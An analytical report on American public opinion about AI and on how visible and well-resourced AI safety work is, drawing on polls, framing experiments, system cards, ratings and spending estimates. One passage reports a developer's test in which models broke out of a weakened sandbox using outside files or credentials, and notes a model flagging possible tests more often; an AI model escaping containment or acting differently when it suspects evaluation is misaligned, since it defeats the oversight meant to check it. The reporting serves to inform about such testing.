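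The Annenberg data are also a weak test of whether progress makes safety look neglected. Annenberg asked about the government, not about the companies' safety work, and there is no sign that people noticed more progress over the period. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in spring and 76% in summer, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The interviews ended on 19 July, before most of that summer's widely reported incidents.

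### Do data centres stand in for AI in general?

In a statement published by ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, the pollster Seb Wride of Public First argued that opposition to data centres reflects "growing concern about AI in general" and not only worries about water and energy. Planning applications give people a formal say that they don't have over new AI models.

That may explain why so many people oppose data centres. It explains less well why opposition rose, since Annenberg found no rise in general pessimism about AI over the same months. In its summer survey, opposition was also almost the same among people who never used AI (64%) and heavy users (60%), even though heavy users were far less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

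Public First's slide deck *The opposition to data centers* (2026) describes the opposition as "uniquely American" for now and reports that more Americans have come to see data centres as a drain on resources. People in other countries can use the same AI models, so progress in those models is unlikely to be the main reason for opposition that appears only in the US. Beliefs about local electricity and water fit the pattern better.

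Polls also differ on how many Americans oppose AI data centres and on whether opposition has grown faster among Republicans or Democrats. In early March, Gallup found that about 7 in 10 Americans opposed AI data centres in their area (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, 2026). Annenberg's figure from roughly the same weeks was 49%, but 30% of its respondents chose "neither", while almost everyone in Gallup's survey picked a side. From spring to summer, Annenberg found that opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Polls by Politico and Public First, however, showed it growing faster among Democrats (Washington Examiner, *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*).

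### Experiments with news about AI

Opinion trends can't show how people would have felt if AI had progressed more slowly. Experiments that vary the news people read come closer.

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran an experiment with 1,491 members of a random US panel in March and April 2024. Everyone read three short passages, on language, medicine and romantic relationships. About half read about advances in AI: the language skills of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbots that serve as romantic partners. The others read about scientific work that didn't involve AI: how babies learn language from its rhythm, an experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each passage, participants rated how much they trusted the advance.

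People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The gap was about five times as large for romantic chatbots as for cancer detection, and among men the medical gap was close to zero. If people distrusted AI progress in itself, one would expect the gaps to be similar in size.

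The experiment can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of the uses it described, because the two groups read about different developments rather than the same discovery credited to AI for one group and to human researchers for the other. Many people find a chatbot that acts as a girlfriend unsettling in a way that a finding about brain chemistry is not, so part of the largest gap may reflect dislike of artificial romance. There was also no group that read nothing, so the results can't show whether learning about AI lowered people's trust or learning about other science raised it.

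Nikolova and Angrisani also asked participants how afraid and excited each passage made them, whether they understood it, and whether the advance could benefit humanity. Statistically, these four reactions accounted for about 90% of the medical gap, and excitement was the most important. Fear was the most important for language. This offers the hypothesis some support, because GPT-4 was the advance in the experiment most like the systems that alarm people. But participants weren't asked what they feared, and it could have been job loss or cheating in schools as easily as poor safety testing.

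A media-framing experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025 came closer to measuring a preference for caution. In May 2024, the researchers gave some of their 3,165 volunteers a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length on the harm AI could do in those areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. All the volunteers then answered questions on seven-point scales.

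The article about harm lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points compared with the control group. It raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and added 0.31 points to agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The article about benefits, which said AI would soon diagnose disease more accurately and tailor lessons to each pupil, raised support for development by 0.24 points and had no detectable effect on the other two answers. News of impressive capabilities therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people want more care.

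The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. Impatient people, who may hold different opinions, could therefore remain in the control group but not in the other two. This affects the comparison between the two articles much less, since the same rule applied to both.

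How much people read probably matters too. The earlier experiment *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* used a single sentence to present AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

News about AI can also change views on regulation without mentioning capabilities or safety. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. People may therefore want stricter rules because they worry about energy, as well as because they believe developers neglect safety.

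None of these experiments varied only how fast AI was improving, so the hypothesis still lacks a direct test.

### Jobs, personal use and politics

Fear for jobs is the strongest rival explanation for the recent rise in concern among young adults. McClain and Park report that in Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs grew from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year, during which the share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of those aged 18 to 34 believed that AI had already replaced them or someone they knew at work, which is probably more than the true share.

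The timing also makes fears about jobs a possible cause of the jump in 2023. That year, Hollywood's writers and actors held one of the longest strikes in the industry's history, partly because they feared AI would replace them (Fortune, 2026). Part of the strike took place between Pew's two surveys.

But job fears explain older people's views less well. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of 50- to 64-year-olds who expected fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 9 points. Worry about one's own job doesn't follow the age pattern either. Among people who work, Annenberg's spring figures imply that about 33% of adults under 30 feared losing work or hours to AI, compared with about 48% of those aged 30 to 49. Young people may worry more about careers they haven't started yet than about their current jobs.

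Faster progress in AI may well also make people more worried about it, because they fear losing their jobs to more capable systems. That would not mean they think developers neglect safety, since a perfectly safe system could still replace them.

Personal use is a poor explanation for growing concern. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Annenberg found that heavy users were the least pessimistic about AI. If using AI made people less pessimistic, wider use should have reduced concern. People who already liked AI may have been the ones who chose to use it.

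Heavy users of AI don't fit the hypothesis well either. They see AI's progress at first hand, yet in Annenberg's summer survey 63% of them said the government has done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of people who never use AI. The gap is small enough to be noise, and most heavy users still want more regulation. Many people apparently like the technology and also think oversight of it is inadequate.

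Party loyalty explains some of the largest recent changes. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. A Republican had replaced a Democrat as president in between. Lack of confidence in the companies also rose among Democrats, from 59% to 65%, and fell among Republicans, from 60% to 53%, although the national figure stayed at 59%.

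In Jones's daily survey, Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Democrats and Republicans have access to the same AI systems, so progress in those systems can't by itself explain why their views moved in opposite directions.

Party cues may also explain the recovery that Navigator Research found in autumn 2026. Among Republicans, the margin of favourable over unfavourable views rose by 16 points between September and October, a few weeks after Trump hosted AI executives and argued that their companies should regulate themselves. Republicans may have followed his lead, or alarm over the summer's incidents may have faded. Most people seem not to have followed the details, since 59% had heard little or nothing about his order to rename AI "Super Intelligence". The October margin among Republicans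 was also close to December 2025's, so the September figure may have been a temporary dip.

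## Can outsiders see the safety and ethics work that is done?

Anyone online can read the results of many safety tests, because several frontier developers publish a system card with each major model. But visibility also depends on whether people find those results, understand them or hear about them from someone else. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for all users and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, for approved organisations. The tests of this model show how much information can be lost before it reaches newspaper readers.

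### From a test to a headline

In one exercise reported in the system card, Anthropic assessed whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2, its threshold for models that could help people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Participants used the model to work on a research problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements, and graders rated their reports.

Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the card. Sixteen participants worked on each problem, and 13 in one group and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model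 had not crossed the threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have reversed it. Readers can see the evidence, but without a cut-off they can't check how it led to the decision. Participants also reported serious problems with the software around the model, so the exercise may have underestimated what the model could do with better tools.

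System cards cover ethics work too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, includes tests of bias, child safety and political even-handedness. These topics are close to what the public cares about, since a majority in Anthropic's own survey wanted the government heavily involved in child safety. But the card's summary describes the child-safety results only as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. A parent who read the summary would learn that the new model was about as safe for children as the old one, but not how safe either was.

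Few parents will get that far, because the cards are very long. Anthropic's June 2026 card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the internet forum LessWrong, and even this specialist reviewer skipped parts of the card. The card's list of changes shows that Anthropic corrected small errors two days after publishing it, so anyone who wrote about it on the first day used the uncorrected version. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would take roughly two hours to read, at about 28,000 words by the count in Free Systems' *Model Cards*. That project has turned 28 cards from nine developers into illustrated trading cards so that lay readers can compare models and spot gaps in their safety evidence.

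Specialist reviewers also filter what they pass on. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tries to skip the parts of a card that look exactly as expected. This makes sense for readers who want news, but it can omit routine passes, which are also evidence that somebody ran the test. If reviewers mostly report surprises and problems, their readers may come to think safety work is rarer and less successful than it is.

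Most journalists probably start from the company's announcement rather than the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with software projects, electronic devices, the physics of black holes and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Speed and price come next, followed by safety. Headlines about the release had similar priorities:

- *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics at a lower price* (Gangwar, 2026), in Android Authority
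- *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (Goel, 2026), in Business Standard
- *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: Build operating system, design devices, and more*, in Business Today
- *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, in PYMNTS
- *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), in Help Net Security

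Only the last of these mentions the result of a safety test. Someone who saw just the other four would learn that AI had become faster, cheaper and more capable, and that OpenAI had restricted one of its models.

People who clicked through to the articles learned a little more. In a short passage on safety testing, Goel wrote that Anthropic considered the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) to be low, and the safeguards as robust as those of the previous version. She gave no test scores and didn't mention the biology exercise. Business Today did report a biology result, but it concerned ability rather than safety. The model had correctly predicted the structure of 28 out of 34 virus shells.

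Help Net Security, which writes for security professionals, reported a different safety test in much more detail. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain a program. The model could complete most of them only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The article also named METR, Frontier Design and the UK government's AI Security Institute as outside organisations that had tested the model before release.

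This looks like a large improvement, and it could reassure people who think safety work is making no progress. But the headline omits a caveat. In testing, the model's responses raised the possibility of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A model that behaves well when there are signs of a test may behave differently without them.

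Outsiders can also easily miss disagreement among experts. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. He pointed to a report from a few days earlier in which METR estimated that AI was making this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, though METR had tested an early version of a closely related model. The technology site TechCrunch connected the launch to METR's report, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). Goel's passage on safety, however, gave only Anthropic's side.

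Five headlines about one release can't show how the press divides its attention between safety work and new products. Researchers would have to classify a large sample of AI stories and count product launches separately from accidents and disputes, because conflict brings safety into the headlines and routine testing seldom does. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), published by The Next Web in June, is an example of coverage prompted by conflict.

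### What the public has heard

A survey included a question about that dispute a week later. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the order gave no details of the security concern.

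Anthropic replied that the weaknesses found with this method were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also described its red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours on this in the weeks before release. Many of the readers who learned of this work will have done so from a company's defence of a model that the government had just restricted.

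The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe" (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Thirty percent chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The published question doesn't name the model, but Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) refers to a current battle between Anthropic and the government over a new model. Given the dates, this was almost certainly the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

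The 56% is therefore the share of people who had not followed one news story, which is much narrower than not knowing about safety work. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, only 35% were unsure. It was also reasonable to have no opinion on the specific question, because the government had not given Anthropic its detailed reasons and few people would have read a 319-page card. Many of those who chose a side were probably expressing general trust in the government or in AI companies.

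Verasight's June article reported that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic, but didn't mention that 56% had no opinion. A reader could easily think that the public had weighed up the dispute and sided with the government. Verasight's later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), did include the 56% figure.

People's awareness of AI products also varies widely. Verasight showed them a list of AI tools and asked which ones they had heard of:

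| Developer | Tool | Share who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 90% |
| Google | Gemini | 83% |
| Meta | Meta AI or Llama | 67% |
| Microsoft | Copilot | 66% |
| Anthropic | Claude | 51% |
| xAI | Grok | 51% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 31% |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 27% |

About half of adults in Verasight's survey did not recognise Claude, even in the week after the government's order. Few of those people probably knew how Anthropic tests it, and those who did recognise Claude may not have known either. Verasight did not ask whether people had heard of red teaming, system cards or government safety institutes, so its results suggest low awareness of safety work but do not measure it.

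In the same survey, 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. Some supporters may not have known that several companies already do. Others may have known but wanted a legal duty, because a company that publishes voluntarily can stop. The question also had no "not sure" option, which probably raised the figure.

When people do hear about what companies present as safety work, many doubt the motive. Verasight told respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry and asked what the proposals were mainly for. Forty-three percent said they were primarily designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were meant to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. The other 33% were unsure or said they did not have enough information.

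The question described no actual proposal, so people had to judge the companies' motives. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the 43% doubt the companies' benevolence. More information might not change their minds, because they could read a proposal and still think it was meant to keep competitors out. Adults under 30 were the least likely to be unsure (24%) and the most likely to think the proposals served the companies (53%). Among people aged 65 and over, 38% were unsure and 39% thought the proposals served the companies.

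Verasight recruited some of its panel through random postal addresses and text messages, and the rest through targeted online advertising. Its reported margin of error of 2.8 points is therefore too small, but that hardly affects the gap between 43% and 9%.

### What large companies disclose

Most people also come across AI through employers, banks and shops, which publish much less about it than frontier developers do. In August 2026, the research organisation Just Capital reviewed the public disclosures of 1,002 of the largest US companies. It looked for nine things, including board oversight of AI, a policy to protect personal data and training for employees in using AI. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 498 companies, nearly half, disclosed none of them.

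Other results from the review were:

| What the company discloses | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 26% |
| A policy that mentions protecting personal data or privacy | 23% |
| A policy that mentions human oversight | 14% |
| A policy on preventing harm, deception or manipulation | 10% |

These figures are weak evidence about safety work on the most capable models, because most of the 1,002 companies use AI rather than build it. If a supermarket chain has no published policy on preventing AI harm, outsiders might be missing information about a customer-service chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Such a policy would be mostly ethics work, which matters to customers and applicants but has nothing to do with whether a frontier model could escape human control.

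Anthropic and OpenAI were among the few frontier developers in the review, but only Salesforce, which sells business software, disclosed all nine items. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages of test results but left out at least one item on the list, which includes investment in local communities and the effect of AI on jobs. The list suits large employers in general, so a frontier developer's score on it is a poor guide to its safety testing.

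The review also can't show what companies do in private. A bank might test its lending program for bias without disclosing it, or publish principles that its staff ignore. Just Capital sells a service that shows companies how their disclosures compare with their competitors', so it benefits if companies consider disclosure important. It published the review with a poll on pausing AI development, under a title that links corporate silence to public worry, though neither the poll nor the review tests that link.

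### Two ratings of AI developers

Two regular ratings cover the companies that build AI models. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. (A foundation model is a large general model on which other products are built.) The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

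Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as companies becoming more secretive, but part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones, so a company could lose points while publishing the same information as before. It also rated DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. If these companies disclose less than the others, they lower the average even if no company has changed its behaviour. Measuring the real change would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

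The index measures openness about models in general, and safety testing is only part of that. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's June models, mentions the lengthy system card but lists the models' size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A developer can therefore publish a lot about its safety tests while disclosing very little about how it built the system. Openness also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a company could earn points by openly describing careless practices.

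One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, joined Google, which the index rates, in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had settled all the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Wan and colleagues later published the work in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for caution about advanced AI, rates safety more directly. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas and came from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. It summarised the results in a two-page scorecard, from which these grades come:

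| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

"Existential safety" concerns whether a company has a credible plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. The three highest-rated companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. So in the experts' view, safety work that falls short of what the most advanced systems would need is a bigger problem at these companies than secrecy about that work.

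The lowest grades are harder to interpret because the experts relied so heavily on what companies publish. A low grade can mean that a company does little safety work or that outsiders can't see the work it does. For example, the experts found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. xAI may not have one, or it may have one that publishes nothing and did not come up in the questionnaire.

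There are also objections to the grading itself. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C+ means that all seven broadly agreed or that some gave an A and others a D. The institute that convened the panel also organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. One panel member, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". The experts may well be right, but a panel convened by an industry group might have graded the same evidence more generously.

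The index reached the public through headlines that emphasised its criticisms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. This was one of the index's main findings and arguably the most newsworthy, but the institute also praised OpenAI for its external testing and Anthropic for its transparency. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the grades in its title and explained in the article that they do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

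## How much safety and ethics work is there?

Besides using expert grades, we can check whether the public is right about neglect by counting safety papers, the people who work on safety full time and the money they get. Safety is a small part of AI on every available count, but the counts cover very different things. Its share is one in 35 when counting papers, for example, and about a thousandth when counting money.

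### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts research articles on AI safety worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, or roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety research grew by 312% over those years, but other AI research grew too.

ETO has since extended its data to 2024, and its newer figures imply that about 3% of AI articles are on safety. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles by American authors from 2019 to 2024, which it gives as 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same years, roughly 10% of all AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in total, and the 56,000 on safety are 2.8% of them.

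The increase from 2% to 3% may not be real, because ETO also improved its records of where authors work and changed how it sorts articles into fields. The older figures give about 13,500 American safety articles, more than the newer figures give, even though ETO reports that American output was growing. Changes in the data must explain at least part of that difference. Safety papers have become much more common at the main machine-learning conferences, so the share may have risen since 2024.

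ETO's *How we define AI safety* gives a broad definition that includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. Staff labelled a sample of articles by this definition and wrote simple rules, mostly keywords, to find similar ones. They kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. They then used the rules to train a program that sorted all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database.

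The 3% is therefore too high for anyone interested mainly in loss of control or misuse of the most capable models. A paper on keeping a factory camera accurate in poor light could qualify. The figure is also incomplete for ethics work, because ETO counts research on removing bias from AI systems but leaves out most work on privacy, most public policy research and arguments about what fairness means.

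The count also seems to miss much of frontier developers' safety work. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes the engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93, and the Chinese search company Baidu, in tenth place with 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it, probably because they publish much of their research as blog posts and system cards rather than journal or conference articles. Publication counts also exclude work that companies keep private.

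The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index as safety or non-safety work, based on their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

However, Anthropic may not have cut its safety research. The author points out that its product teams may have started to publish more. One post can also represent a week's work or a year's, and a title is weak evidence of what a paper contains. The favourable finding about OpenAI is more credible because the author thinks the safety share should be very high.

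Some research makes AI both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field, describes the method as having "dissolved into mainstream" machine learning. Safety's share of AI research is much larger if all such work is counted as safety than if none of it is.

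### People

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, gives a total of about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. These figures come from a list of organisations that explicitly present themselves as working on AI safety. They exclude a professor who studies the reliability of language models in an ordinary computer science department, and many engineers who build safeguards into products as part of a wider job. The wiki also cites an estimate of "several thousand people" from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. That estimate includes researchers at universities and the large developers.

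In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. This is a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the larger totals for the whole field.

These headcounts mostly leave out ethics work in ordinary companies. A survey of business leaders by Stanford University and the consultancy McKinsey suggests this work is spreading. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, and the share that put specialist AI governance staff in charge rose from 14% to 17%. However, a policy may change little in practice, and the survey had no respondents in China.

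### Money

Most Americans and most investors think AI companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, according to a survey that Just Capital (2025) published with The Harris Poll and the Robin Hood Foundation. Just Capital then surveyed executives, and Quartz reported that most of them planned to spend only 1% to 5%. Neither Just Capital's announcement nor Quartz's article gives the size of any of these majorities.

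The executives were corporate leaders in general, and many presumably buy AI rather than build it, so they may reasonably plan to spend less on safety than a frontier developer would. Most members of the public had probably not thought about safety budgets before the poll, so the percentages it listed may have influenced their answers.

The survey also measured how cautious people wanted companies to be, rather than whether they thought companies were neglecting safety. Just Capital found that the top AI developers and users had not disclosed what they spent on safety, so people could not compare their 5% with actual spending or tell whether a frontier developer was spending more or less.

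The few public estimates of total AI safety spending are poorly supported. EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* puts worldwide spending at about $500 million to $1 billion a year, and another wiki, Longterm Wiki, puts the part from charitable donors at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the larger figure must be partly guesswork. Government spending is also hard to add up. The UK announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but that was start-up funding rather than a yearly budget.

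Even rough figures show how far spending is from 5% of the industry's largest expense. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly for data centres and the chips inside them. The calculation is:

- 5% of $725 billion is about $36 billion.
- The wiki's estimate of $500 million to $1 billion is 0.07% to 0.14% of $725 billion.
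- Safety spending would have to grow 36-fold to 72-fold to reach $36 billion.

Even if the wiki's estimate were ten times too low, safety spending would be at most 1.4% of the total. The gap may also be growing, because the four companies' planned spending rose 77% from the year before, while the number of technical safety researchers is growing 21% a year by the wiki's estimate.

But $725 billion is a questionable denominator. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, while safety spending goes mostly to salaries and computing time. Some of the capital spending, such as that on Amazon's warehouses, has nothing to do with AI. Companies also run safety tests in the data centres this money pays for, so part of the $725 billion supports safety work without appearing in a safety budget.

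Much of the computing power goes to customers who are not developing frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI teams at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If frontier development cost half of the $725 billion, 5% of that cost would be $18 billion instead of $36 billion.

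Just Capital's own example is even harder to interpret. Just Capital claims in its announcement that 5% of recent AI investment would be "in the hundreds of billions". Total investment would have to be $2 trillion for 5% to reach even $100 billion. Just Capital may have added up many companies' plans over several years or confused the total with the 5%.

An invented company shows how much the definitions matter. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on AI, of which $7 billion goes on running models for customers and $3 billion on developing new ones. It spends $180 million on work that is purely about safety and another $300 million on training that makes its models both safer and more useful:

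| What counts as safety spending | Share of all AI spending | Share of development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Only the purely safety work ($180 million) | 1.8% | 6% |
| Both kinds of work ($480 million) | 4.8% | 16% |

The company could truthfully claim to spend 16% on safety, while a critic could truthfully put the figure at 1.8%. If developers started publishing their safety spending, the numbers would be of little use without agreed definitions.

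Companies outside the AI industry disclose a little more about their plans, at least in anonymous surveys. Stanford HAI reports that among organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, and 22% budgeted $50 million or more. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1% of that. The survey results don't show what share of each company's AI budget these amounts were, so they can't be compared with the public's 5%.

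### Do people who work on AI share the public's view?

AI researchers know more than the public about what safety work exists, so the charge that developers neglect safety would be more credible if researchers agreed with it. Two recent studies compare researchers' views with the public's, but neither included a question on whether developers do enough.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers who had published papers on AI, conducted in June and July 2024. The team is British, but the respondents worked in 92 countries and only 11% were in the UK. The team compared their answers with those from separate 2023 surveys of the UK public. It reported no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

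The researchers were far more positive about AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public. But when asked to pick harms from a list, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

In the survey's best-known result, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk, such as human extinction, when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term and speculative risks. However, the question allowed only one answer, so someone who fears both extinction and cyberattacks, but finds cyberattacks slightly more worrying, would not be counted in the 3%.

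The team also put closely related answers in separate categories:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Someone worried that people will lose control of AI could be counted under either "alignment and control" or "existential risk". Safety work also covers malicious use, the most common worry. The results are good evidence that few researchers in 2024 considered extinction the biggest problem, but not that they thought safety work unnecessary.

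Other answers may reflect dissatisfaction with the companies. A majority of the researchers agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Since 77% of the sample worked at universities or research organisations, the results reflect academics' views more than those of frontier developers' staff. Only 7.6% of those invited took part, and the survey took place two years before the incidents of summer 2026.

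*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public in 2025, mostly in Europe. It found that 83% of the public respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% of the practitioners. When asked about the more distant future, 77% of the public respondents and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect.

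The public group was probably unusually hostile to AI. Its 83% is far above the figure in any of the American surveys of AI's overall effect, even those that offered no middle answer. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. The practitioners' 46% is also uncertain. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and this sample wasn't random.

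One question did concern the ethics of the companies' conduct. Ninety percent of the public group opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without the owners' explicit consent, which is a common industry practice. Among the practitioners, 64% opposed it and 31% were in favour.

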